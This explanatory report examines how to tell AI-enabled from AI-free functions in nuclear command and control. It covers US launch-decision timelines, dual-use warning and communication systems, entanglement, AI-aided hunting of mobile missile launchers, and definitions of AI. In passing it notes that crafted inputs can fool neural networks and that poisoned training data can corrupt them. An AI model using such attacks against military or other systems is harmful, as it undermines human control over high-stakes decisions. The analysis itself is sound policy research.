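# Separating AI-enabled from AI-free functions in nuclear command and control

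## How nuclear command and control works, and what an AI-free function would be

Nuclear command and control (NC2) is the exercise of authority over nuclear weapons, from planning and monitoring to the decision and its execution. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and people through which leaders exercise that authority. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Jack Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, distinguishes NC2 as the ways and NC3 as the means, though writers often use the terms interchangeably.

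Several nuclear-armed states have promised that humans will control the use of nuclear weapons. But the sensors, networks and analysis tools that support a decision to use them also serve conventional forces, and armed forces are quickly adding artificial intelligence (AI) to their conventional work. Anyone who wants to hold a state to its promise, or to write a better one, needs to know which nuclear command and control functions use AI.

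The United States publishes far more about its system than any other nuclear-armed state, so most of what follows describes American practice. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems in US NC3. *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* (Harvey, 2019) describes an architecture little changed since the 1970s, in which some parts serve only the nuclear mission and others also carry general military traffic. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes Russia's system as similarly vast and old, China's as simpler and free of Cold War hardware, and India's and Pakistan's as centralised under bodies led by their prime ministers. Because of these differences, a claim that a function is AI-free may need different wording for Pakistan than for the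 United States.

### The five functions

US doctrine divides NC2 into five functions. Force management means assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying nuclear forces. Planning means developing and revising plans for using the weapons. Situation monitoring means collecting, assessing and distributing information about forces, possible targets, emerging nuclear powers and world events of interest. Decision-making covers assessment, review and consultation when leaders consider using a nuclear weapon. Force direction means carrying out the decision, and includes stopping an operation or disabling a weapon.

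Situation monitoring can draw on nearly any information. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) lists its sources as sensor data, field commanders' assessments, classified intelligence and open sources. The official wording of the function also varies. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) gives the five functions as worded in the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which has the much narrower "detection, warning, and attack characterization" instead of situation monitoring. A government that promised AI-free detection and warning would be promising much less than one that promised AI-free situation monitoring, though each could claim to have covered the same function.

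### Always and never

All five functions must meet what Cortino and Murphy call the "always/never" requirement. When the president orders a launch, the forces must always be able to carry it out, whatever the conditions. No weapon may ever launch or detonate by accident or without presidential authority. Hays uses the technical terms "positive control" for the first demand and "negative control" for the second.

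Positive and negative control conflict. Redundant radio links and crews on constant alert serve positive control. Negative control depends on obstacles to using the weapons: two operators must act together, no single person has enough information to complete a critical step alone, and permissive action links, the electronic locks on most US weapons, stay locked until they receive an authenticated code. Errors have occurred without AI. Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, reports knowing of an exercise in which US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the headquarters responsible for US nuclear forces, mistakenly retransmitted an exercise launch order as a real one.

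### From a launch to an order

Blair, a former missile launch officer, also reconstructed minute by minute how the United States would respond to a Russian missile attack. In the table, NORAD is the joint US-Canadian command that warns of attacks on North America.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the hot plume of the rising missile and send the data to warning teams at NORAD, STRATCOM and the Pentagon |
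| 4 | NORAD and STRATCOM teams report no, medium or high confidence that a nuclear missile threatens North America |
| 4 to 9 | At medium or high confidence, staff notify the president and dial advisers into a conference |
| 9 to 10 | STRATCOM's commander briefs the president on the threat and the response options, and recommends one |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight; warning teams confirm the attack; computers update the predicted targets |
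| 10 to 17 | The president hears updates, deliberates and may consult others |
| 17 to 17.5 | The president names an option to the Pentagon war room, which checks the president's identity with secret codes |
| 18 to 20 | The war room formats and transmits the launch order |
| 20 to 22 | Crews authenticate the order; missile crews set targets, unlock the missiles and send launch signals |
| 22 to 27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
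| 27 to 30 | The first Russian warheads detonate in the United States |

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* divides the warning work into four steps. In surveillance, sensors around the world detect and report events. Correlation merges the sensor data with intelligence about possibly hostile events. Warning is a validity check in which staff use automated displays and confirm by voice with the sensor sites. Assessment is the judgement of whether an attack is in progress, based on the sensor information and the NORAD commander's opinion of it.

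A series of secure conferences runs alongside this process. In Hays's account, participants in the first conferences assess early warning data, a missile attack conference follows if the evidence of an attack grows stronger, and participants in an execution conference oversee the transmission of orders. The series can stop partway. In 1979, a training tape at NORAD produced a false picture of an attack, and a threat assessment conference followed, but not a missile attack conference.

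The main technical guard against a false alarm is dual phenomenology, the practice of confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor that rely on different physical effects. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor, and radars bounce radio waves off the missile later in its flight. Sunlight glinting off high cloud might set off a false alarm in an infrared sensor, but it would produce no radar echo.

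It is less clear how strictly the rule applies. Saltini and colleagues write that the US system triggers an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. But in Blair's timeline, the president hears of the attack and receives a recommended response before the ground radars detect the missiles. Harvey puts radar detection at 10 to 20 minutes after launch, which is consistent with Blair's timeline, and Hays accepts that satellite indications alone might be enough to wake the president. Most likely, two-sensor confirmation is required for the final assessment but not for the first phone call. If so, for about ten minutes the assessment depends mainly on one kind of sensor and the software that processes its data. An AI tool used at that stage would have more influence than its formal role suggests.

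Estimates of the president's thinking time vary widely. In a separate paper on launch authority, the Congressional Research Service says a missile would take about 30 minutes to arrive from Russian territory and half that from a submarine closer in, and it reports analysts' estimates that the president would have less than 10 minutes to decide. Blair's schedule leaves about seven minutes. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows two or three at best. The differences probably come from how much time each analyst subtracts for confirming the attack and getting missiles out of their silos, and no real attack has tested the estimates. There may be no decision process at all if a quiet submarine near the coast fires a low-flying cruise missile at Washington, an attack that Harvey describes as coming with zero or very short warning.

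The time pressure comes from one option, launching land-based missiles before enemy warheads destroy them. A president can instead ride out the attack, because missile submarines at sea would probably survive it, and a crisis that grows out of a conventional war might leave days or weeks to deliberate. Harvey argues that the slower decision requires far more information, and he compares the Cold War decision to a multiple-choice test and the modern one to an essay. A president facing limited nuclear use would want to know how the conventional fight is going, whether the strike was accidental, what allies are saying and how many innocent people a nuclear response would kill. Most of those answers come from intelligence staffs and conventional commands, so the president is likely to receive more AI-derived information in a slow crisis than in a fast one, even though the slow one sounds safer.

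### Automation and machine learning

Software already does much of this work. Saltini and colleagues list programs that characterise threats from raw sensor feeds, track the readiness of nuclear forces, show commanders their options and the consequences, and compose the launch message once a human has decided. Alerts go out automatically when the data cross thresholds that people wrote down in advance and that an auditor can in principle read.

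Machine learning means programming a computer by fitting a model to data instead of writing out its rules. To tell rocket plumes from forest fires in infrared images, for example, engineers collect many images labelled with the right answer. They start with a model, a mathematical function containing thousands or billions of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer repeatedly runs the images through the function, measures how far its answers fall from the right ones, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. Engineers then usually freeze the numbers and run the model on new images, which is called inference. The large language models behind chatbots are first trained in much the same way, except that the data are text and the right answer is the next word. The finished plume detector relies on its adjusted numbers, not a written rule for what a plume looks like, so its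 behaviour depends on what the training data included. Data on nuclear decisions are scarce. Shanahan points to two wartime uses of nuclear weapons and relatively few serious crises.

Automation bias is people's tendency to trust a machine's output more than it deserves. Shanahan expects it to be worst under time pressure, ambiguity and extreme stress, conditions present during most of Blair's timeline. He is just as wary of a commander dismissing the machine's output on gut instinct.

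### An easy promise and a hard one

A government can easily promise to keep AI out of the launch decision because the decision is a small, clearly defined act. One person picks an option and gives a code, and the war room sends a message that Blair puts at half the length of a tweet. A government gives up little military capability by ruling AI out of that step. Shanahan counts automated launch authority among the dangers that are "relatively easy to proscribe".

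"AI-free" is much harder to define when it has to cover everything that informs the decision. Humans on the warning team report high confidence in an attack four minutes in, but they may be relying on satellite data that a learned model has filtered. They may also have had days of intelligence briefings that drew on image-recognition software or a language model's summary of foreign news, perhaps without the briefer knowing. Shanahan worries that nuclear decision-makers could be unaware that AI in neighbouring systems is shaping their understanding of events. If the definition also excludes AI further upstream, such as in the weather forecast or in an assistant that helped write the display code, hardly anything qualifies as AI-free.

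An AI-free function is a task whose output depends on no AI system, given a stated definition of AI and a stated limit on how far upstream to trace its inputs. An AI-enabled function is a task whose output depends on an AI system, either directly or through information the task receives. The warning team's report could be either, depending on where the limit is set.

Specialists disagree about how much AI is in US NC3 now. Saltini and colleagues judged in July 2025 that integration of cutting-edge AI was very probably under way. Two months later, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal NC2 procedures. Saltini and colleagues' view rests on STRATCOM's stated plans and on agreements that brought OpenAI and Anthropic models into US nuclear weapons research. The agreements are only suggestive evidence, because they concern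 laboratory research rather than command and control. But Shanahan's view depends heavily on the word "directly", since STRATCOM's commander had told the Senate in March 2025, as Hays quotes him, that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". Much of the information needed to settle the question is secret.

### Four tests of separability

Separability is the degree to which AI can be distinguished from the rest of a function and removed from it. Four tests measure it, and their order matters because a component must be found before it can be traced or removed.

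1. *Can anyone identify the AI?* This takes a definition that an engineer can apply to a particular piece of software, and then an inventory. A plume filter with a fixed threshold and one with learned settings may look identical to the officer using them, and a contractor's update could replace one with the other.

2. *Can anyone trace its influence?* A model's output can pass through data fusion, a written summary and a spoken briefing before it reaches a decision-maker. Once the correlation step has merged several sources into one track on a screen, the screen may no longer show which of them involved AI.

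3. *Can operators remove it without losing the mission?* For the warning team, that means switching the model off and seeing whether a reliable report still arrives by minute four. If the volume of data has outgrown what the staff can read, or if nobody has practised the manual method, taking the AI out damages the "always" half of always/never.

4. *Can the state show others that the AI is absent?* A government might pass the first three tests in private and fail here, because evidence good enough to convince a rival could also show that rival where to attack. The audience matters all the same. Shanahan warns that the mere perception that a state is bringing AI into its nuclear command could be destabilising, and a rival acts on what it believes about the system.

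## Finding which surveillance and targeting systems serve both nuclear and conventional missions

An auditor who wants to find the AI in a nuclear function first needs a list of the systems that feed it. Many of those systems are dual-use, which here means they serve both nuclear and conventional military missions. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, wrote in 2015 that most US NC3 systems support both, and Saltini and colleagues still relied on that judgement ten years later.

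### Why the list has no clean edge

The practical way for an auditor to build the list is to pick one decision, such as the warning team's report four minutes after a missile launch, and work backwards. The team reads a display, a processing centre feeds the display, a ground station feeds the centre, and a satellite feeds the ground station. Intelligence summaries also shape what the team expects to see that day. For each item, the auditor writes down who owns it, which missions use it, and whether the team could still report on time without it. The auditor then asks the same questions about whatever feeds that item.

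This search has no clear end point. Shanahan counts over 100 separate NC3 systems in the US Air Force alone. He adds that even thorough descriptions leave out a "staggering number" of non-nuclear networks, platforms and sensors that feed or connect to the nuclear enterprise, or could do so. A system with no link to nuclear command today may gain one through a software update, or in a crisis when an officer forwards an image.

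The United States has dedicated warning radars, but Hays also lists "contributing" sensors, such as the radars on Navy missile defence ships and the AN/TPY-2 missile defence radars in Japan, South Korea and Israel. A third category, "collateral" sensors, includes some weather radars, which occasionally pick up something relevant to missile warning. Listing only the dedicated radars would avoid including weather radars, but it would also omit a ship that might have the best track of a missile rising from East Asia.

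A radar can become dual-use without being modified. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, judged that only one US early-warning radar, at Fylingdales in Britain, was likely to matter much in defending against conventional ballistic missiles, because the others were out of reach of such weapons. If China or Russia builds longer-range conventional missiles, more of the US radars will also serve in conventional missile defense.

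Certification gives a firmer boundary, because a list of certified systems would at least be finite. The Pentagon formally certifies some systems for nuclear use, after a process meant to ensure that they add no error or ambiguity to the chain of command. But the rules are classified, and Hays warns that the military is deploying new satellite networks, which may contribute to NC3, faster than it can work out how to certify them. An auditor probably needs both a list of the certified systems and a ranking of the uncertified ones by how much a wrong answer from each would change a nuclear assessment.

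### What the two missions share

The Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) makes the first detection in Blair's timeline of an attack. Its satellites detect a short-range missile aimed at an air base in the same way as an intercontinental missile aimed at Nebraska, so the same data can alert both the president and a missile defence battery. Earlier American warning satellites also served a conventional mission in the 1991 Gulf War, when they detected Iraqi Scud launches. If engineers add a learned filter to speed up warnings to troops, the filter may end up in the processing chain that also warns the president.

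Nuclear and conventional missions also share communications satellites. Advanced Extremely High Frequency (AEHF) satellites carry launch orders over links that resist jamming. The system has nuclear certification, but Hays writes that it has been used primarily for conventional communications. The Space Force plans to replace AEHF by the 2030s with satellites built to accommodate AI, which could manage traffic and spot faults. If that software chose the route for a launch order, force direction would depend on AI, even though the software would not assess an attack or recommend a response. The overlap between nuclear and conventional communications could shrink if conventional users move to a separate family of protected tactical satellites, which is also in development.

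Some systems also have civilian users. Most of the sensors that detect nuclear explosions are carried on GPS satellites, which also provide positioning for guided bombs and civilian vehicles.

Sharing is harder to see where people do the work. The National Military Command Center in the Pentagon is the main hub for managing both nuclear and conventional forces. According to GovCIO's *Stratcom Commander*, an account of an August 2026 speech by STRATCOM's head, Admiral Richard Correll, the command relies on the Defense Intelligence Agency, which supports military operations worldwide. If an analyst there used a language model to draft a report for a conventional command and a nuclear planner later read it, a wiring diagram would not show the link.

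Targeting data are the fourth kind of overlap. Planners of nuclear strikes and of conventional air campaigns both need to know where another state's air bases, command posts and missile garages are. In what Saltini and colleagues call adaptive targeting, staff update nuclear targets during a crisis using databases of maps and intelligence, along with the output of the warning and decision-support systems. Decision-support systems summarise information, assess a situation or propose options to a human who decides. Project Maven, an AI programme that the Pentagon established in 2017 and that uses computer vision, could feed such databases. Shanahan names Maven among the seemingly unrelated applications that can affect nuclear decisions.

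### Why states share

Cost is the obvious reason to use the same systems for nuclear and conventional missions. The Congressional Budget Office, cited by the Congressional Research Service, estimated in 2025 that sustaining and modernising US NC3 would cost $154 billion over ten years. A second set of satellites for conventional users would add to that. Coverage is another reason. SBIRS already watches for launches worldwide, and a missile defence radar in Japan is much closer to possible launch sites than any radar in North America.

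Nuclear leaders also hope to gain resilience by borrowing from conventional networks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, so that if one path for a message fails, they can find another. But Acton writes in his history of the US system that cost-cutting after the Cold War reduced the number of backups, and that the nuclear system came to depend more on dual-use assets. Replacing a dedicated network with a conventional one reduces resilience, so sharing helps only when the conventional network is an extra path.

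The last reason is speed. General Anthony Cotton, then STRATCOM's commander, praised AI's ability to sort quickly through intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) data, the information a state collects and analyses about other states' forces and activities. He wanted commanders to have one picture of the whole situation. That picture is valuable because it combines nuclear and conventional information, which is also why an AI-free version is so hard to produce.

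### The plan to connect NC3 with conventional command

Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) is the Pentagon's effort to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. The Department of Defense's *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) Strategy* (2022) divides the task into "sense", "make sense" and "act". AI belongs mainly to "make sense". Machines would take large amounts of data directly from sensors, combine and process them, and pass on the results so that commanders could decide faster than an opponent.

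One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications with JADC2. The public explanation is one sentence, a commitment to "collaborate and integrate" with the nuclear systems "where appropriate". Janes (2021) reported that the classified strategy would include specifics on how to implement JADC2 in nuclear command systems. STRATCOM and Air Force headquarters asked the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) to develop a single conceptual architecture for JADC2 and the nuclear systems.

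The Pentagon has since extended the plan to allies and renamed it CJADC2, with the added C standing for "combined". AFCEA, a professional association for military communications, still lists nuclear integration among CJADC2's five lines of effort. It is unclear how far the work has progressed. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites GAO's 2025 recommendation that the Pentagon develop a framework to guide CJADC2 investments and measure progress. This implies that three years after the strategy, auditors still saw no adequate way to judge how much of it existed. In July 2026 Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, still described the integration of nuclear and conventional systems as something the Pentagon "plans to do". *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) also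 quotes Correll's statement to Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission". Correll was talking about the analysis of large data streams. His statement does not place AI in any particular nuclear function, but it suggests that STRATCOM is very unlikely to be wholly free of AI.

Separating AI-enabled from AI-free functions depends more on which way data flows between systems than on whether they are connected. If NC3 only sends warnings to conventional commanders, AI output from the conventional network can't reach NC3 through that link. If NC3 also receives the network's fused picture, it receives any model output included in it. The public statement about integration is consistent with both arrangements.

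Hays expects CJADC2 to aim for an ambitious architecture in which AI would fuse data from missile defence ships, AN/TPY-2 radars, satellites and the upgraded early-warning radars, and would assign tracking jobs among them as conditions changed. To keep nuclear warning AI-free, engineers would then have to give the warning team a separate feed directly from each radar and prevent the network's software from controlling where the radars look.

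### What is known about China and Russia

Chinese official documents describe principles but give little detail about how nuclear command works, so most accounts rest on secondary sources. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) draws on a 2024 report for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US research centre. China's Rocket Force has both nuclear and conventional missions. In a nuclear campaign, orders would "most likely" go from the Central Military Commission, the top military body, directly to the launch units, bypassing the joint command that runs conventional operations. According to the report, information from a growing network of radars and satellites goes to joint theatre command posts for analysis and distribution, so warning data apparently take a different path from launch orders.

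If that inference is right, China sends nuclear launch orders through a fairly separate channel but shares early-warning information with its joint theatre commands. A Chinese promise to keep AI out of launch orders would then cover that channel, while a promise about early warning would also affect the theatre commands. Outsiders cannot yet confirm either the separation or the sharing.

Even less is public about Russia. Acton says that the Russian and Chinese systems are "probably" growing more reliant on dual-use assets, as the American system is, and that open sources contain too little information to show how many backups they have. But he noted in 2019 that Russia's and China's early-warning radars generally could not detect existing US non-nuclear weapons, and that their warning satellites might have played no part in conventional operations until then. This reasoning from physics and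 geography suggests that Russian warning sensors were less shared between nuclear and conventional missions than American ones, at least at that time.

Shanahan, by contrast, writes that the line between nuclear and other systems is even more blurred in some other nuclear-armed states, but does not name them. The two views are compatible if the blurring is mostly in command posts and missile units. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace assembled Russian and Chinese teams to study the risks of sharing systems between nuclear and conventional missions because, it said, almost all the participants in the debate had been American.

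### Entanglement

Entanglement is the mixing of nuclear and conventional forces or support systems, so that action against one can affect or threaten the other. James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, made the best-known case that it could start a nuclear war. Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, argued that non-nuclear weapons increasingly threaten dual-use command and intelligence systems, including those in space. Together with his 2019 essay, the argument runs as follows:

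1. A state uses the same satellite for nuclear warning and for conventional war.

2. During a conventional war, its enemy has a good conventional reason to destroy the satellite. Suppose the United States is firing conventional boost-glide missiles, which a rocket accelerates before they glide to their targets. Ground radars would mostly miss them, but Russian warning satellites could detect the launches. The United States would then want those satellites gone.

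3. The enemy has the means, such as anti-satellite weapons or a cyberattack.

4. The strike also damages the victim's nuclear warning. Acton calls this an "incidental attack". It does more damage if the victim has few backups.

5. The victim knows that the satellite has stopped working and has to guess why. Blinding the warning system is also a sensible first move for someone about to launch a nuclear attack.

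The abstract of *Escalation through Entanglement* names three sources of pressure that could follow. The first is crisis instability, a state's fear that it will lose its nuclear forces unless it uses them first. The second is "misinterpreted warning", in which the victim mistakes a conventional operation for nuclear preparation and reacts to that. The third is the "damage-limitation window". A state that expects a nuclear war may want to reduce the harm by shooting down incoming missiles or striking launchers before they fire. It needs its sensors for both, so as it loses them, it may feel that it has to act while it still can.

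Kroenig and Massa (2021), in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, reject the theory that these systems are destabilizing. They say its supporters rarely explain why a leader would deliberately start a nuclear war in the circumstances it describes. They argue that most versions assume a state must "use or lose" its weapons, which they call a false dilemma because leaders almost always have other options. They also point to the practical obstacles to a pre-emptive nuclear strike. In the Cold War, the 1991 Gulf War and the rivalry between India and Pakistan, they find no case in which dual-use systems led to nuclear escalation. They conclude that the United States can keep relying on such systems and keep targeting those of its adversaries.

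A more recent event supports them. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones struck a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons.

Their argument is strongest against the idea that a leader would calmly choose a nuclear first strike because a satellite was disabled. It is weaker against misinterpreted warning, where the leader misunderstands what is happening and may believe that nuclear war has already begun. A leader could also respond by dispersing missiles or raising alert levels, which the other side might misread in turn. The historical record offers only limited reassurance, because none of their cases was a large conventional war in which two nuclear powers were destroying each other's satellites, and Ukraine has no nuclear weapons with which to follow up an attack on a radar. Most likely, a single attack on a shared system would not cause nuclear use,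 but a series of them in a war between major powers would be much more dangerous. The evidence is too weak to estimate the probability of nuclear use in either case.

JADC2 could add to the problem. Kimball warns that a state might take a cyberattack on a conventional command network as a threat to its nuclear arsenal if the two were integrated.

Removing AI would not disentangle nuclear from conventional missions. If engineers stripped every learned model out of SBIRS, it would be just as useful in a conventional war and just as attractive a target. A state could also build satellites only for nuclear missions and fill them with AI. Separating AI from nuclear functions is therefore a different project from separating nuclear from conventional forces, though the first would be easier to check in dedicated nuclear systems. Pledges not to attack shared systems address entanglement without changing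 the software.

### Finding missiles that are meant to hide

Targeting is also dual-use in another sense, because a tool that belongs entirely to a state's conventional forces can still threaten another state's nuclear weapons. Commanders want to find truck-mounted conventional missiles before crews fire them at air bases and ships. A tool that finds those trucks can also find trucks carrying nuclear missiles.

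Forces hunting missiles sometimes cannot tell whether the ones they find are nuclear or conventional. China's DF-26, for example, can carry either type of warhead. Acton, quoted in Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, imagines American forces hunting DF-26s they believe to be conventional and destroying nuclear ones by mistake. China would probably see that as an attack on its nuclear deterrent.

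Mobile launchers survive by moving and hiding, so a searcher has to find them before they move again. *Left of Launch*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that machine-vision models may support the detection of mobile launchers and improve "tipping and queuing", in which a detection by one sensor directs another to take a closer look. A radar satellite might detect a large vehicle outside a garrison, a model might flag it as a possible launcher, and scheduling software might assign the next camera satellite to check. AI can speed up both reading the images and choosing where to look next.

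An AI model cannot produce an image when no sensor has a view. Suppose a launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour. Ten minutes after the last image, it could be anywhere within about 7 kilometres, an area of roughly 140 square kilometres. After an hour, the area is about 5,000 square kilometres. Roads and terrain narrow the search, but adding satellites would help more than improving the model.

False alarms are the other difficulty. If there were 100 launchers among 10,000 similar trucks, a model that correctly classified 99 percent of each would find 99 launchers and wrongly flag 100 trucks, so about half of its detections would be wrong. Analysts could check the detections against other sensors, but that takes time, and the launchers keep moving.

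No government has published figures for how well AI tracks mobile nuclear launchers. The public case that it works rests mostly on what the technology ought to be able to do. CSIS says it "may" work, and Shanahan presents reliable tracking as a dangerous scenario without claiming that anyone can do it. In the best-known wartime hunt for mobile launchers, in 1991, coalition aircraft flew many missions against Iraq's Scud launchers, but the US Air Force's own postwar survey could not confirm that they had destroyed any. Satellites and image recognition have improved enormously since then, so the Scud hunt is a poor guide to present performance, but it does show how much decoys and quick departures can help crews protect their launchers.

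To avoid retaliation, an attacker would need to find all of a state's launchers at once, which is much harder than finding some of them some of the time. If the attacker could locate each of 100 launchers with 95 percent probability, independently of the others, it would still expect to miss five, and its chance of finding every one would be about 0.6 percent. In practice the errors would not be independent, because a single good intelligence source or effective decoy could determine whether most of the force is found.

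Submarines are even harder to track. Seawater absorbs radio waves and light within short distances, so navies search mainly by sound. Machine learning can help pick a faint engine out of ocean noise, but only if a microphone is close enough to record it. There is no public evidence that any state can use AI to follow quiet missile submarines reliably across the open ocean.

Launcher crews can also evade detection by using tunnels, building decoys, or moving when they know no satellite is overhead. States can try to fool or corrupt the opponent's AI model. A 2018 report from Tsinghua University in Beijing, cited by Saalman, argued that the instability AI causes is "not completely unsolvable" and gave the example of strengthening missile silos to survive a first strike. But AI may also help the side searching for the weapons. Saltini and colleagues expect it to help distinguish real warheads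 from decoys. It is not obvious which side would gain the advantage, or whether that side would know it had.

Some countermeasures to tracking are themselves dangerous. A state that doubts its missiles can hide might build more of them, as Kimball warns. It might move them out of their bases early in a crisis, which would make accidents and unauthorised use harder to prevent. It might also attack the satellites tracking them, which could be dual-use. Shanahan worries that a loss of confidence in the ability to retaliate would increase the incentive to strike first. This could happen even if the tracking does not work very well, as long as the state being tracked believes that it might.

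Removing AI from NC3 would not reduce this threat. Even if the United States removed every model from its warning, planning and launch systems and could prove it, its conventional ISR could still use AI to search continuously for Chinese launchers. Chinese planners would have less reason to fear an American launch caused by a software error, but their concern for their own missiles would be as justified as before.

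## Deciding what counts as AI

An auditor with a complete list of the systems that feed nuclear command would still need a definition of AI to tell which of them use it, and specialists use the term for very different things. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin 2025) starts from the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition, "the science and engineering of making intelligent machines", which doesn't help someone inspecting a radar's software. By a broad definition, American missile warning has used AI since it began, even though it ran for decades without anything that a narrow definition would count as AI.

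### Technique, function and consequence

One option is to define AI by technique, as any software whose behaviour was learned from data. This definition singles out learned software because people generally cannot interpret it. Lin, a security researcher at Stanford, points out that nobody can turn an advanced model's numbers into an explanation of its answers. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, add two weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. Crafted inputs can make a neural network give a confident wrong answer, and tampering with the training data can make a model learn the wrong thing.

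This definition is fairly easy to apply. The auditor asks the developers how they made the software and looks for training data and a file of learned numbers. But the definition leaves out dangerous software that people wrote by hand, and it doesn't clearly separate AI from simple rules fitted to data. For example, an engineer who sets a detector's alarm threshold after studying 500 past launches has also fitted a number to data. If the worry is that nobody can read the rule, a sensible test is whether a person can look at the finished software and say why it gave a particular answer. This test distinguishes a network with a million parameters, which fails it, from a single threshold.

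A definition by function counts any software that classifies, predicts or recommends as AI, however it works internally. The US National AI Initiative Act of 2020 takes roughly this approach, covering machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions. An auditor can apply the definition with a user manual and no access to the code. If a contractor quietly replaces a fixed plume filter with a learned one, the list of AI functions stays accurate because the filter was already on it. But nearly all useful software in nuclear command classifies or predicts something, so a state that promised to do without AI under this definition would have to plot missiles by hand.

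The third option is to count anything whose error could change a nuclear decision. This is closest to what people fear, but it has little to do with AI. It would include the NORAD training tape of 1979 and the failed computer chip that made American warning displays show nonexistent missiles in June 1980. This test is therefore useful only after another definition has identified what is AI, to pick out the AI whose errors could matter.

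It also takes by far the most work to apply. For every component, someone has to imagine a failure, follow it through everything downstream, and judge whether a leader would have acted differently. Some of Lin's criteria for lower-risk uses could shorten the work, such as whether people have time to review the output and can check it against a clear right answer. The result would still depend on the circumstances, since a false missile track is more dangerous during a war than on a quiet day. Testing components one at a time may also miss errors that build on each other. Shanahan warns that minor errors could have disproportionate effects once several AI models operate in connected systems.

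### Six items under the three definitions

The hardest of the six items to classify is the statistical tracking filter, which estimates where a missile is and where it is going. The best-known type is the Kalman filter, which dates from 1960. It first predicts the missile's present position from its last known position and speed. A radar measurement then arrives and disagrees slightly, so the filter combines the two:

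new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction), where K = P / (P + R)

P is the variance of the prediction, meaning the square of its typical error, and R is the variance of the measurement. If the prediction is 100 kilometres with a typical error of 2, and the radar reads 103 kilometres with a typical error of 1, then P is 4, R is 1 and K is 0.8. The new estimate is 102.4 kilometres, which is closer to the radar reading than to the prediction because the radar is more reliable. The filter repeats this with every measurement.

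If AI is defined by technique, it makes more sense to leave the filter out, though a treaty lawyer could argue for including it. The filter constantly updates from data, which resembles learning, but people wrote its equations, the equations stay the same, and anyone can check the arithmetic. Engineers may tune the error settings on recorded tracks, which is fitting on a very small scale.

| Item | By technique | By function | By consequence |
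| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed-threshold missile detector | No | Yes, it classifies | Yes, a false alarm could reach the president within minutes |
| Statistical tracking filter | No, apart from tuned settings | Yes, it predicts | Yes, a bad track gives the wrong predicted target |
| Neural-network image classifier | Yes | Yes, it classifies | Yes, if it feeds warning or nuclear targeting |
| Language model that summarises reports | Yes | Unclear, because summarising is not on the list | Yes, if nuclear staff rely on the summary |
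| Predictive maintenance | Usually; some versions use simple formulas | Yes, it predicts | Rarely, for example if a key radar fails unexpectedly in a crisis |
| Word-processor autocomplete | Usually; older versions look words up in a list | Yes, it recommends | Almost never |

The definition by function barely separates the items, because it covers five of the six and would also cover the language model if it included "summarises". The other two definitions give nearly opposite results. The detector and the filter could do enormous harm, but the definition by technique excludes both and includes autocomplete.

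Lin writes that staff in nuclear command almost certainly use autocomplete when they write papers, and he calls this an entirely uncontroversial use of AI. A government that claimed to have no machine-learning software anywhere in nuclear command would therefore probably already be wrong. The error would be trivial, but a rival could use it to discredit the rest of the claim.

The most practical approach combines two of the definitions. An auditor can build the inventory by technique, because engineers can identify which technique each function uses, and then use consequence to decide which entries a promise has to cover. The second step excludes autocomplete and most predictive maintenance, but not predictive maintenance on equipment without a spare. The threshold detector and the tracking filter belong on a separate list of conventional automation, which needs its own safety checks.

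### Automation before machine learning

That separate list would be long. In 1958, the US Air Force began operating the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), an air-defence network against Soviet bombers. Radar stations sent data over telephone lines to vacuum-tube computers, which merged it into tracks on a screen. An operator picked a target with a light gun, and the computer worked out an interception course. It could then steer a fighter through its autopilot or guide a Bomarc anti-aircraft missile, one version of which carried a nuclear warhead. Computers running software that people had written line by line were combining sensor data and guiding nuclear weapons more than 60 years ago.

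In October 1960, computers at the new early-warning radar in Thule, Greenland, classified echoes from the rising moon as a massive missile attack. The software had followed its rules, but the people who wrote them had not allowed for the moon. Horowitz and colleagues call such rule-based programs "first wave" AI and say they work well in predictable settings but often badly in situations their designers did not foresee.

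Automation also spread into targeting and the transmission of orders. In the 1960s, technicians took most of a day to give a Minuteman missile a new target. In the 1970s, the Command Data Buffer system let launch crews do it remotely in under an hour. Horowitz and colleagues list rapid retargeting among the functions that states have automated, along with rockets that broadcast launch codes to missile silos from above.

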